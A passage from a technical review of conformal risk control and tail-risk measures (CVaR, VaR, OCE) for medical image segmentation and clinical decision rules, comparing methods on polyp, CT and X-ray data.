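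They tested the method on 798 polyp images that PraNet had not seen in training. Each of the 1,000 trials used 200 images for calibration and 500 for testing. The limit on CVaR at β = 0.8 was 0.40, with a target confidence of 90%. The order-statistics method in the table bounds CVaR using a single sorted loss.

| Method | Share of trials within the limit | Average mask size |
|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 1.000 | 47.0 |
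| Berk–Jones, tail only | 1.000 | 41.9 |
| L-statistics | 0.844 | not reported |
| Occupancy | 0.935 | 20.1 |

The occupancy method more than halved mask size, though Shi and colleagues give no unit for it. The two older methods were extremely conservative. With Berk–Jones, the test CVaR was on average 0.32 below the limit of 0.40, so the masks were much larger than the limit required. With the occupancy method, the average gap was 0.12.

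Most of the gap between the 84.4% recorded for L-statistics and the 90% target probably reflects the choice of test. Chen and colleagues aim to limit the CVaR of the whole population, whereas each trial checks the CVaR of one batch of 500 images. By the same normal approximation as before, a bound with exactly 90% confidence for the population would hold in only about 86% of such batches.

Shi and colleagues also limit the risk on average, as CORC does, by averaging over the arrangements instead of taking a quantile. On the polyp images, the mean test CVaR was then 0.379 for a limit of 0.40 and 0.077 for a limit of 0.10. They describe the earlier solution by Yeh and colleagues as dependent on training, but CORC also works on a network that is already trained.

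### What the occupancy guarantee covers

The main theorem by Shi and colleagues covers only the next m patients. This suits a hospital that plans to audit its next 500 scans. A hospital that keeps its threshold for years needs the limiting version for very large m, in which the bins' shares of patients are the gaps between n sorted random numbers. The printed formula for this version places patients at the lower edges of their bins. This would give a bound of 0 after a flawless calibration record, so the hospital should use the upper edges here as well.

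A more serious problem is that the proof treats every rank as equally likely, even though it ranks the arrangements by risk and this ranking depends on the calibration losses. The arrangements are equally likely only while those losses are unknown. If the losses happen to be low, for example, most future patients will land in the top bin. The argument works for a single future patient, because the ranking is then always the same, but it can fail for larger batches.

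A small example shows the size of the error. Two calibration losses and two future losses are all uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the risk measure is the average, and the confidence is 50%. The proof requires the future patients' average, after the move to the upper edges, to be within the bound at least 50% of the time, but this happens only 40% of the time. The average of the future losses themselves is within the bound 62.5% of the time, so the guarantee still holds in this case because the upper edges add slack. The proof does not show that this slack is always enough.

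Another difficulty is that the RCPS proof, which Shi and colleagues adopt, relies on a fixed λ at which the true risk equals α. The risk of a future batch varies with the batch, so no such fixed λ exists.

The method still met its 90% target in experiments, where its limits held in 90.4% to 95.9% of trials across three data sets and two measures. But experiments don't guarantee that a limit will hold, and a hospital that must prove its limit to a regulator has safer options.

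### Choosing a method by risk measure

| Method | Risk measures | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| OCE-RCPS | mean, CVaR, entropic risk and other OCEs with a nondecreasing φ | proved for any number of independent cases |
| Quantile risk control | mean, VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles; also entropic risk | proved for any number of independent cases |
| L-statistics | mean, VaR, CVaR and many other weighted averages of quantiles | proved only for infinitely many cases |
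| Occupancy | mean, VaR, CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles | gap in the proof for batches of more than one patient |

OCE-RCPS bounds VaR indirectly, through CVaR. VaR is never above CVaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR also holds for VaR. The method also extends to an average of CVaRs at several levels, which is not an OCE. The hospital chooses one reserve per level, averages each patient's penalized losses across the levels, and bounds the mean of these averages.

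A hospital that knows it wants to limit CVaR or entropic risk should start with OCE-RCPS and the betting bound, which adapts to the observed losses. Quantile risk control is the better choice if several parties will ask for different measures later, or if the hospital wants to limit VaR itself. Shi and colleagues did not include OCE-RCPS in their comparison, so it is unknown how its masks would compare with those of the occupancy method at 200 calibration cases.

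## Choosing a diagnosis or treatment under a tail-risk limit

A hospital can enlarge a mask until it misses little of a lesion, but no single setting like λ ranks discharge, a further scan and a biopsy from risky to safe, because they harm different patients in different ways. The hospital instead needs a table that gives the loss for every combination of action and true diagnosis, and a rule that turns the model's probabilities into an action. Because these losses vary in severity, CVaR can distinguish between policies that miss the same number of diagnoses.

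### One patient, three rules

All numbers in this example are invented. A model assigns a lung nodule on a scan an 80% probability of being benign, 14% of being a slow-growing tumour and 6% of being an aggressive one. The losses include harm from the action itself, so a biopsy has a loss of 0.30 even if the nodule is benign.

| Action | Benign (80%) | Slow-growing (14%) | Aggressive (6%) | Mean | VaR, β = 0.9 | CVaR, β = 0.9 |
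|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | **0.116** | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Further scan | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.162 | **0.20** | 0.62 |
| Biopsy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.303 | 0.30 | **0.33** |

Discharge has the lowest mean loss, because the nodule is probably benign. The scan has the lowest VaR, because its loss is at most 0.20 in 94% of cases, and VaR does not depend on the loss of 0.90 in the other 6%. The biopsy has the lowest CVaR, which is the mean loss over the worst 10% of cases. For discharge, those are the 6% with an aggressive tumour and another 4% with a slow-growing one, so its CVaR is (0.06 × 1.00 + 0.04 × 0.40) / 0.1 = 0.76.

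### Planning for the worst plausible diagnosis

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, developed the VaR-type rule for use when the true probabilities of a patient's possible diagnoses are unknown. The rule forms a set of plausible diagnoses for each patient and selects the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. In the example, the smallest set with at least 90% probability contains the benign nodule and the slow-growing tumour. The worst losses in this set are 0.40 for discharge, 0.20 for the scan and 0.30 for the biopsy, so the rule selects the scan.

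The worst loss within the set is also a ceiling that the hospital can quote for that patient. Kiyani and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest average ceiling, subject to the actual loss staying within its ceiling for at least a share β of patients. They prove that the best such policy always forms a set of diagnoses and then plans for the worst one in it, so limiting the search to policies of this kind does not raise the lowest achievable average ceiling.

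The share β is an average over patients, so the sets' coverage can differ between patients. The optimal method gives up coverage where including a rare diagnosis would raise the ceiling most. A patient with a small chance of a disastrous disease is therefore a likely candidate to be left uncovered.

To build the sets of diagnoses from data, the method adds the new patient to the calibration set once for each candidate diagnosis, as if that diagnosis were true. Each time, it finds the least cautious setting at which at least a share β of all the patients, including the new one, have their diagnosis in their set. It keeps the candidate if the new patient's set contains it at that setting. If patients are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee holds however poor the network is.

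### What the chest X-ray tests measured

Kiyani and colleagues tested the rule on a public collection of chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. They used ChatGPT to draft the table of benefits, on a scale from 0 to 10, and offer the table only as a proof of concept.

A policy that maximized the average benefit chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. The VaR-type rule at β = 0.98 cut that share to below 10% and reduced the average benefit by less than 5%.

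The result of this comparison is due largely to a weak network. Under this table, taking no action is better on average than additional testing only if the network gives "normal" a probability above about 54%, so it must have given most of the COVID-19 X-rays a high probability of being normal. The table also makes additional testing a very safe choice, because testing has the best worst case for every possible set of two or more diagnoses.

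Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) later repeated the task at β = 0.95 in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, and the sets held 3.25 of the four diagnoses on average. At least three quarters of the patients must therefore have had a set of two or more diagnoses. If the table was the same, the rule sent all of those patients for additional testing, which largely explains why it made few critical mistakes.

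Zhu and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that a guarantee averaged over all patients can fail for those who receive a particular action. For example, suppose 90% of patients are sent for tests and 10% are discharged. If losses exceed their ceiling for 2% of the first group and 32% of the second, the overall rate is still the promised 5%. Zhu and colleagues' method calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so that the guarantee holds for the patients who receive it. In their test, the older rule never selected quarantine, while the new one selected it for 2.72% of patients, and the average set of diagnoses grew only to 3.37. They leave an extension to CVaR for future work.

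### Counting the diagnoses outside the set

In the nodule example, the VaR-type rule would still order the scan if the scan's loss for an aggressive tumour were a thousand times larger, because that diagnosis is outside the set. To account for such losses, *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) adds a penalty to the worst loss inside the set. The penalty is 1 − β times the amount by which the worst loss outside the set exceeds the worst loss inside, or zero if it doesn't. The total is the highest expected loss possible when the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least β.

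At β = 0.9, the nodule patient's scores are 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.46 for discharge, 0.27 for the scan and 0.305 for the biopsy. The scan still has the lowest score, but by a much smaller margin than before. The optimality proof requires the set to have probability β for each patient. Data cannot generally ensure this, so in practice Wang and Dobriban use sets that reach β only on average.

They repeated the chest X-ray task with a loss table in which severe mistakes carried ten times the loss. As β fell, the losses of the VaR-type rule rose sharply, while their own rule stayed stable and made almost no critical mistakes. Part of the explanation is again the loss assigned to an unnecessary test, which is 6 in the new table, compared with up to 100 for sending a sick patient home. For a patient whose set contains only "normal", no action therefore scores 100 × (1 − β) and additional testing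 scores 6. Once β is below 0.94, their rule orders additional testing for every patient.

That policy may be right if the table is right. But a hospital with a queue for its scanners would assign a larger penalty to testing, which could make the advantage of these rules much smaller.

### The least expected penalty above a reserve

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, which appeared in August 2026, derives the corresponding rule for any OCE. To find the policy with the lowest OCE, the hospital must minimize over both the policy and the reserve t, in either order. With t fixed, the problem can be solved separately for each patient by choosing the action with the smallest expected penalty E[φ(loss − t)], given that patient's image. The hospital then searches over the single number t.

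For CVaR, only the excess over the reserve counts, and the choice of action in the nodule example depends on t:

| Reserve t | Expected excess, discharge | Expected excess, scan | Expected excess, biopsy | Action | t + 10 × excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 0.162 | 0.303 | Discharge | 1.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.103 | Scan | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.003 | Biopsy | 0.33 |

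The best reserve is 0.30, and the rule selects the biopsy. The diagnoses whose loss does not exceed the reserve again form a set. The CVaR rule minimizes the average excess over the reserve for diagnoses outside this set, whereas the VaR-type rule minimizes the worst loss inside its set.

The choice made by the VaR-type rule also changes more abruptly. As probability shifts from the benign diagnosis to an aggressive tumour, the rule selects the scan as long as the probability of the aggressive tumour is at most 10%. Just above 10%, the aggressive tumour enters the set and the rule selects the biopsy.

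The CVaR rule also has a drawback: awkwardly, a patient's recommendation can depend on who else attends the clinic, because all patients share one reserve. Suppose that a tenth of a clinic's patients are like the one above, and that each of the others has a 99% chance of a benign nodule, 0.8% of a slow-growing tumour and 0.2% of an aggressive one. The best reserve is now 0, and the rule discharges everybody, for a CVaR of 0.16. Giving only the high-risk patients a biopsy would raise CVaR to 0.32, because the worst tenth would then consist mostly of people who had a biopsy for a benign nodule. The recommendation for the patient above therefore changes from biopsy to discharge, even though the scan is the same.

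A hospital could avoid this by calculating CVaR separately over each patient's possible diagnoses, and in this example it would then always recommend the biopsy. Löhr and colleagues decided against this method. It requires each patient's true probabilities, and averaging the separate CVaRs lets good results for most patients offset very bad results for a few. The simpler remedy is to define the population more narrowly, for example as patients whose nodule is large enough to make a biopsy a serious option.

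### Certifying the policy

The model's probabilities may be wrong, so the hospital has to check the policy on calibration patients with known diagnoses:

1. Fix a list of candidate reserves in advance.
2. For each reserve, let the model choose an action for every calibration patient.
3. Look up the true diagnoses, average the penalties that these actions would have incurred, and add the reserve and a safety margin.
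4. Keep the reserve with the lowest total, provided that the total is at most the risk limit α.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and covers all the reserves at once, much as in Learn Then Test. The OCE of the chosen policy is therefore at most α with confidence 1 − δ. This guarantee holds even when the probabilities are poor, although the chosen actions will be worse.

For CVaR, the certificate also closes the gap that Zhu and colleagues found in the VaR guarantee, at least for common actions. A CVaR limit at β = 0.9 bounds the average loss in any group that includes at least a tenth of the patients, so it covers the patients who receive a particular action if at least a tenth of all patients receive it.

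As in segmentation, Hoeffding's simple bound requires a large margin. With 800 calibration patients, thirty reserves, β = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.63 at a reserve of 0. The sharper bounds are also valid here if the hospital divides δ by the number of reserves.

The paper's tests concern wireless transmission, so they are not medical evidence. In the more realistic test, a base station with eight antennas aims its beam at a user in a simulated Munich street scene, knowing the user's position only approximately. The loss is the share of the channel's capacity that a poorly aimed beam wastes. The goal was to keep the mean loss over the worst 20% of cases at or below 0.25 with 95% confidence, using 12,000 calibration cases. The VaR-type rule exceeded this limit in 53.4% of 500 trials and the OCE rule in none.

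The VaR-type rule does not guarantee a limit on CVaR, so its failures mainly show that the choice of risk measure matters in practice. The 500 trials redrew the test cases but apparently not the calibration set, so they are a weak test of the 95% confidence level.

### Probabilities that stop being honest

These action rules account for tail risk after the model has output its probabilities. Developers can instead account for it in the probabilities themselves, by choosing them to minimize the CVaR of a prediction loss. Löhr and colleagues prove that the probabilities that minimize this CVaR are generally not the true ones.

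In one example, there are two possible diagnoses, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The average log-loss is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. CVaR counts only the part of the loss above a threshold, which the example sets at 0.5.

A diagnosis with a reported probability of 0.61 has a log-loss of 0.5 if it is correct. The model can therefore lower the probability of the more likely diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.61 without any penalty. This raises the probability of the other diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.39, which reduces the loss when that one is correct. The expected excess falls from 0.222 to 0.087, but the average log-loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

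Under mild conditions, the theorem covers every loss whose average is lowest when the probabilities are honest. The main condition is that honest probabilities would produce a loss above the threshold for some possible diagnoses but not all.

A doctor who read 0.39 as a real probability could be badly misled. Whenever the more likely diagnosis has a true probability above 0.61, the optimal report is 0.61 for that diagnosis and 0.39 for the other. A patient with a 35% risk of cancer and a patient with a 0.1% risk would therefore both be reported as having a 39% risk, and a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 30% would order one for both. The report matches the true probabilities when they are near an even split, so the distortion affects the patients about whom the model could have been most informative.

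The size of the distortion depends on the threshold, which is the VaR of the model's own losses. At a threshold of 0.1, the model could report probabilities of up to 0.90. At 0.69 or above, it could avoid every penalty by always reporting a probability of 0.5. The heart-disease network that Gupte and colleagues trained on CVaR may have come close to doing this.

A hospital can have the model report calibrated probabilities for doctors to read and apply caution separately, in the rule that recommends an action. Such a rule, for example the OCE rule, combines the calibrated probabilities with the loss table. Using the distorted probabilities in that rule would count the same caution twice.

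### When the probabilities are uncertain

Every rule based on probabilities is most vulnerable when the model has seen few similar cases. Löhr and colleagues therefore replace the single probability estimate with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the training data.

The method compares a new image with the training images, using the features that the network extracts. Each training image counts as evidence for its own diagnosis, with a weight from 0 to 1 that increases with its similarity to the new image. Each diagnosis's share of the total weight is its probability in the central estimate, and the total weight determines how far the plausible distributions may be from that estimate.

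Suppose all of the evidence points to a benign nodule. At the plausibility level the method uses in most of its tests, any other diagnosis can have a probability of at most 0.5% when the total evidence is 10. When the total evidence is 0.1, as for an image unlike almost everything in the training set, the limit is 40%. The method then chooses the prediction or action with the smallest expected excess loss under the least favourable distribution in the set of plausible distributions.

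Löhr and colleagues tested the predictions on PathMNIST, a public collection of small microscope images of tissue, and on copies with artificial image defects at five levels of severity. They measured the CVaR of the log-loss at β = 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. Their method matched or beat two forms of tail-focused training and a rival type of credal set at every level, and its advantage grew as the defects became more severe. Its mean loss was slightly higher than the other methods' on clean images but lower on badly degraded ones.

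Log-loss overstates the benefit of this kind of caution, because a single confident error can make the loss very large. A model that gives every tissue type the same probability has a moderate loss on every image, so it does well on CVaR even though its predictions are useless to the pathologist. The method's predictions approach these equal probabilities as its credal sets grow. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and cannot exceed 2, the method's lead grew less with severity than it did under log-loss. The method also has no formal guarantee, and Löhr and colleagues leave open whether one is possible.

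A simulated triage task gives a better idea of the downside of this caution. Patients are healthy, have flu or have sepsis, and the options are to send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home has a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one has a loss of 8. The training data contained only about six cases of one atypical form of sepsis.

Compared with minimizing the expected cost, the credal method reduced CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same tail rule to a single estimate also lowered CVaR, but at about three times the mean cost, because it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care. When the training data included 30 atypical cases instead of six, minimizing the expected cost gave a CVaR of 7.4, and the credal method gave 6.5.

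## What clinical imaging studies show about individual patients and new hospitals

A threshold that is safe at one hospital can fail at another because the new patients may not be exchangeable with the calibration patients. The randomly split polyp benchmark cannot reveal such failures, so Adhikary and colleagues looked for them in abdominal CT scans.

### Twelve organs in a different group of patients

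Researchers trained nnU-Net on AMOS, a public collection of CT scans, and used 236 AMOS cases to set a separate threshold for each of twelve organs. Each threshold had to keep the organ's mean false negative rate at or below 0.10 with 90% confidence. They applied the same thresholds to RAOS, a collection of 163 scans: 67 from cancer patients, 22 from patients after partial removal of an organ, and 74 from patients after complete removal.

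| Organ | Threshold λ | Mean FNR, AMOS | Mean FNR, RAOS | 95% interval, RAOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duodenum | 0.976 | 0.063 | **0.297** | 0.264–0.330 |
| Gallbladder | 0.949 | 0.063 | **0.161** | 0.131–0.196 |
| Esophagus | 0.950 | 0.064 | **0.152** | 0.139–0.166 |
| Pancreas | 0.893 | 0.063 | **0.152** | 0.138–0.168 |
| Right kidney | 0.259 | 0.064 | **0.143** | 0.130–0.159 |
| Left kidney | 0.310 | 0.064 | **0.130** | 0.124–0.137 |
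| Spleen | 0.139 | 0.064 | **0.105** | 0.098–0.112 |
| Bladder | 0.723 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.074–0.105 |
| Liver | 0.108 | 0.063 | 0.085 | 0.080–0.089 |
| Stomach | 0.718 | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.077–0.093 |
| Left adrenal gland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Right adrenal gland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–0 |

Seven organs exceeded the limit on RAOS. The spleen's interval includes 0.10, but the other six intervals lie entirely above it. The adrenal glands met the limit only because λ = 1 marks every voxel in the scan. Only the bladder, liver and stomach stayed within the limit at a useful threshold.

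When Adhikary and colleagues split the AMOS cases at random, each organ's mean false negative rate stayed within the limit in at least 95% of the splits, so the calibration method was not the problem.

Surgery does not explain the failures either. Averaged over the organs, the FNR was 0.111 in the cancer patients, 0.111 after partial removal and 0.122 after complete removal. Sex and the use of contrast dye also made little difference, so a hospital could not have predicted these failures from a description of its patients. RAOS lacks the scanner and protocol details that might have identified the cause.

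Calibrating on fewer scans made the transfer look better. With 59 AMOS cases instead of 236, the typical number of organs above the limit fell from seven to two. A smaller calibration set requires a larger safety margin, so the masks grew. The liver's λ, for example, rose from 0.108 to 0.386. At a limit of 0.05, typically no organ exceeded it, but eight of the twelve thresholds marked every voxel. A manufacturer that calibrated on too few patients would therefore do better in an audit that only counts exceeded limits.

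### Recertifying the thresholds with local scans

A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on its own patients. Adhikary and colleagues estimated how many labelled scans this takes by drawing 200 calibration sets at each of several sizes from RAOS. They called a threshold usable if it kept the FNR of the remaining cases within the limit and at least half of the voxels it marked belonged to the organ. The table covers the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines the sharper Hoeffding bound with one based on the binomial distribution.

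| Method | Minimum for any threshold, α = 0.10 | Usable threshold, α = 0.10 | Usable threshold, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPS, betting bound | 23 | 25 | 50–80 |
| RCPS, Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 22 | 30–40 | 60–100 |
| CRC | 9 | 10–15 | 25 |

The betting bound's figure of 25 partly reflects how Adhikary and colleagues chose these six organs. They selected organs for which the betting bound produced a usable threshold with 25 cases, so the comparison favors that bound. Even so, the difference at 25 cases is large. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound led to 21 false liver voxels for each true one, while the betting bound led to 0.16.

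The other six organs were much harder. With 25 cases and the betting bound, at most 0.2% of the voxels marked as each organ belonged to it. A usable threshold required about 40 cases for the pancreas and about 80 for the esophagus. The gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands had no usable threshold even with 100 cases.

These counts apply to one organ at a time. With Bonferroni's correction to cover all twelve at once, the betting bound requires 50–60 cases for the six easier organs instead of 25.

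### What a limit on the mean does to the tail

Conformal risk control (CRC) and risk-controlling prediction sets (RCPS) both limit a mean, so neither limits the false negative rate (FNR) for any one patient. To examine results for individual patients, Adhikary and colleagues pooled the test cases from all 200 draws of 25 calibration cases, again with α = 0.10.

| Method | Mean FNR | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest | Share of cases above 0.10 |
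|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 0.066 | 0.175 | 0.922 | 1.00 | 17.4% |
| RCPS, betting bound | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.092 | 0.64 | 1.0% |

Each entry is the worst value among organs whose threshold did not mark everything. There were nine such organs under CRC and six under the betting bound, so part of the contrast arises because CRC's group includes harder organs. This does not explain all of it, because the right kidney is in both groups and, in its worst case under CRC, was almost entirely missed.

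The betting bound did well in the tail because it was cautious about the mean. With only 25 cases, it had to bring the mean FNR down to about an eighth of the limit, which also lowered most of the tail. A larger calibration set would need a smaller margin, which would allow a lower λ and a higher mean. On AMOS, with 236 cases, the mean FNR was about 0.06. A hospital that collects more calibration data could therefore have a worse tail while meeting the same limit.

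CVaR at β = 0.9 is at most ten times the mean, so these figures imply that it was no higher than 0.12 for any of the six organs under the betting bound. Under CRC, the percentiles in the table are consistent with a CVaR of up to 0.56.

Certifying a CVaR limit of 0.10 at β = 0.9 would require far more scans, at least 99 with conformal OCE risk control (CORC) and at least 230 with any method that gives 90% confidence. RAOS has 163 scans in total, which would be enough for CORC's guarantee, an average over calibration sets, but not for a 90% confidence guarantee that a single hospital could rely on.

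### Limiting the number of badly served patients

With less data, a hospital can limit the share of patients whose FNR is too high. Mossina and Friedrich, in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, did this for the polyp images in two ways. One method lowers the cutoff on the pixel scores, as in the earlier experiments. The other does not use the scores and expands the predicted outline one layer of pixels at a time. Each method used 250 calibration images. The table gives the average size of the final mask relative to the original.

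| Share of images covered | Required share of the polyp | Expanding the outline | Lowering the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 99% | 4.1 | 15.2 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.8 | 16.1 |

The two methods perform similarly when the mask may leave out a tenth of the polyp. When the mask must contain nearly all of the polyp, expanding the outline gives much smaller masks than lowering the cutoff, because a very low cutoff also admits pixels scattered across the image. This suggests that the eightfold masks in the experiments of Huang and colleagues result partly from how the masks grow, not only from the CVaR limit.

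The number of added layers could replace λ in CORC or OCE-RCPS, because adding a layer never raises the FNR. But if the model finds nothing, there is no outline to expand, so the highest setting would have to mark the whole image. Mossina and Friedrich did not test a CVaR limit.

The top row of the table amounts to a limit of 0.10 on VaR at β = 0.9, so the model could miss the whole polyp in the other 10% of images. Covering 95% of images instead of 90% raised the average number of added layers from 6 to 41, which suggests that the model's outline was far from the polyp in some images. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to three-dimensional scans.

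When marking healthy tissue is the greater danger, the mask has to shrink. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) raised the cutoff until the false pixels left in the mask covered at most 1% of the original mask's area in 90% of polyp images. The masks kept 53% of their area on average, and the part that correctly marked polyp fell from 87% of the original area to 53%.

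This limit can be weaker than it sounds, because it compares the number of false pixels with the size of the original mask. If the tolerance is 10% and the mask shrinks to a tenth of its size, every remaining pixel can be false without exceeding the limit. In one published example, the final mask contains only healthy tissue.

### Thresholds that adapt to the image

A single cutoff suits some images better than others. If the model gives every pixel of one polyp a score of 0.5 and every pixel of a fainter polyp a score of 0.2, a cutoff of 0.3 finds all of the first polyp and none of the second.

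Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, replace the fixed cutoff with a fixed share of each image's total score. The mask includes the highest-scoring pixels until their scores add up to, say, 95% of the total. If the background scores are zero, this rule marks about 95% of either polyp. Calibration sets the share the same way it would set λ, so the guarantee for the mean FNR still holds.

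The rule works poorly if the background scores are slightly too high. A hundred thousand healthy pixels with a score of 0.01 add up to 1,000, which is more than the total for a polyp of 1,000 pixels. Luo and Zhou therefore use separate images to calibrate the scores so that they match actual frequencies. Their most refined version also groups the images by total score, which roughly indicates the size of the polyp, and calibrates each group separately.

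The comparison used 798 polyp images, 70% for calibration and the rest for testing, with a limit of 0.10 on the mean false negative rate (FNR). Its main measure is the coverage gap, the average absolute difference between the share of the polyp inside the mask and the 90% target. An image whose mask contains the whole polyp therefore counts as 0.10 off target, although this leaves no patient worse off.

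The part of the gap that matters for safety can be calculated from the published figures. The average shortfall below 90% is

(coverage gap − (mean share found − 0.90)) / 2.

Any fixed reserve gives an upper limit on CVaR. With a reserve of 0.10 and β = 0.9, CVaR is at most 0.10 plus ten times the shortfall, which is the average amount by which the FNR exceeds 0.10.

| Method | Mean share found | Coverage gap | Average shortfall | CVaR is at most |
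|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC with one cutoff | 0.900 | 0.157 | 0.079 | 0.89 |
| Share of total score | 0.901 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.81 |
| With corrected scores | 0.901 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| With corrected scores and groups | 0.908 | 0.101 | 0.047 | 0.57 |

Adaptation cut the average shortfall by about 40% while the mean FNR hardly changed, so it helped the patients with the worst masks. The last column gives only upper bounds on CVaR, but the true value under CRC cannot have been low. An image can exceed the 90% target by at most 10 percentage points, so at least 78% of the images must have exceeded it to offset the shortfall in the others. The remaining images had a mean FNR of at least 0.46.

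*Enhancing Image-Conditional Coverage in Segmentation* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains a second network to choose the cutoff for each image. The method trains this network on a smooth approximation of the share of the lesion inside the resulting mask.

An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Enhancing Image-Conditional Coverage in Segmentation*, reports that calibration then shifts all the predicted cutoffs by the same amount to restore the limit on the mean. The summary lists a coverage gap on polyp images of 0.110 for the new method and 0.150 for CRC. By the formula above, the average shortfall fell less, from 0.072 to 0.058, because the new method also found slightly less of the average polyp. An older adaptive method in the same comparison had a larger gap than the new method, 0.119, but a slightly smaller shortfall, 0.056. Ranking methods by coverage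 gap can therefore put them in the wrong order for a hospital that worries mainly about missed lesions.

### Why no method can guarantee a limit for every patient

Each of these methods still provides a guarantee that holds only on average, over all images or over a group of them. Luo and Zhou note that an exact guarantee for every possible image is provably impossible without assumptions about the data.

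To guarantee a hospital a mean FNR of at most 0.10 for every kind of patient, however rare, a method would have to mark nearly the whole image for almost everyone. For any given scan, suppose that one patient in 10,000 has a scan almost exactly like it. A calibration set of 800 cases has a 92% chance of containing no such patient, and the chance is higher for rarer kinds. The calibration data would then look the same whether these patients' lesions lie inside the mask or outside it, so the method can keep its guarantee in both situations only by marking nearly the whole image. The same reasoning applies to every other scan.

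A hospital can avoid this problem by assuming that patients with similar scans have similar lesions, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which the hospital cannot fully check using the calibration data. It can also settle for guarantees within groups it names in advance, which requires enough calibration cases in every group.

For groups too small for this, *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) controls a weighted average of the groups' risks, with weights based on how common each group was in the training data. This prevents the largest group from dominating, but a low risk in one group can still offset a high risk in another. Duchi (2025) studies prediction sets that should contain the true answer about equally often in every group. Fitting a quantile regression on held-out data approximately achieves this, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

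### Warning doctors where a mask may be wrong

A model can also leave its mask unchanged and flag the areas a doctor should check. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) trained a second network to estimate how likely each pixel's label is to be wrong. The system flags every pixel whose estimate reaches a cutoff, and CRC sets the cutoff so that the system misses at most 20% of an image's errors on average.

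One study tested error warnings on photographs of skin lesions and on breast ultrasound. With one cutoff for the whole image, the warnings met the overall limit on missed errors, but they missed 32% of the errors more than five pixels from the predicted outline on the skin images and 36% on ultrasound. Most errors are thin strips along the outline, so catching those was enough to meet the limit even when the warnings missed many errors farther away. The distant errors include entire parts of a lesion that the outline leaves out, which a doctor who follows the outline would not notice.

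Paul and colleagues then calibrated the two regions separately. The share of distant errors that the warnings missed fell to 19% and 21%. The average warned area grew from 9.8% to 11.4% of the image for skin lesions and from 15.1% to 20.0% for ultrasound.

These are still averages, so Paul and colleagues also tried a limit on the number of badly covered images. It works as follows for each region:

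1. For every calibration image with errors in the region, find the highest cutoff at which the warnings miss no more than 20% of them.
2. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a cutoff low enough that a new image has at most a 5% chance of needing an even lower one.

With two regions, at most 10% of images can then exceed the limit in either.

| Images | Warned area, limit on the average | Warned area, limit on the share of images | Images over the limit |
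|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 11.4% | 23.7% | 5.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 20.0% | 38.6% | 8.2% |

The stricter limit held, but it roughly doubled the area a doctor would have to check. Only 49 ultrasound images in the calibration set had distant errors, so the second-lowest value among them determined the cutoff.

No cutoff can make up for a second network that underestimates a serious error. In one ultrasound image, the segmentation model missed a small lesion completely, and the second network responded only weakly to the error. A cutoff low enough to flag the lesion would also have flagged much of the image.

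The warnings also transferred poorly to new patients. On a separate collection of 200 skin images, they missed 26% of the distant errors instead of 19%. Paul and colleagues then recalibrated on half of these images and tested on the other half, using 100 random splits. The average miss rate fell back to 19%, and the warned area grew from 13.9% to 16.2%. The warnings still missed more than 20% of distant errors in 41% of the splits, which CRC's guarantee allows.

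### Adjusting to patients who change over time

Recertification works only until the patients or scanners change again. Chen and colleagues' online method instead updates λ and the reserve after every case.

Suppose a hospital wants CVaR at β = 0.9 to be at most 0.20, the reserve is currently 0.05, and the step size is 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. A patient with an FNR of 0.02 has a penalized loss of 0.05, which is 0.15 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. A patient with an FNR of 0.30 has a penalized loss of 0.05 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.55, which is 2.35 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.05 × 2.35 = 0.1175, more than fifteen times the decrease for the first patient.

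The reserve moves to the value that would have been best for all the losses so far, adjusted towards the middle of the range by an amount that shrinks over time. This keeps the reserve near VaR.

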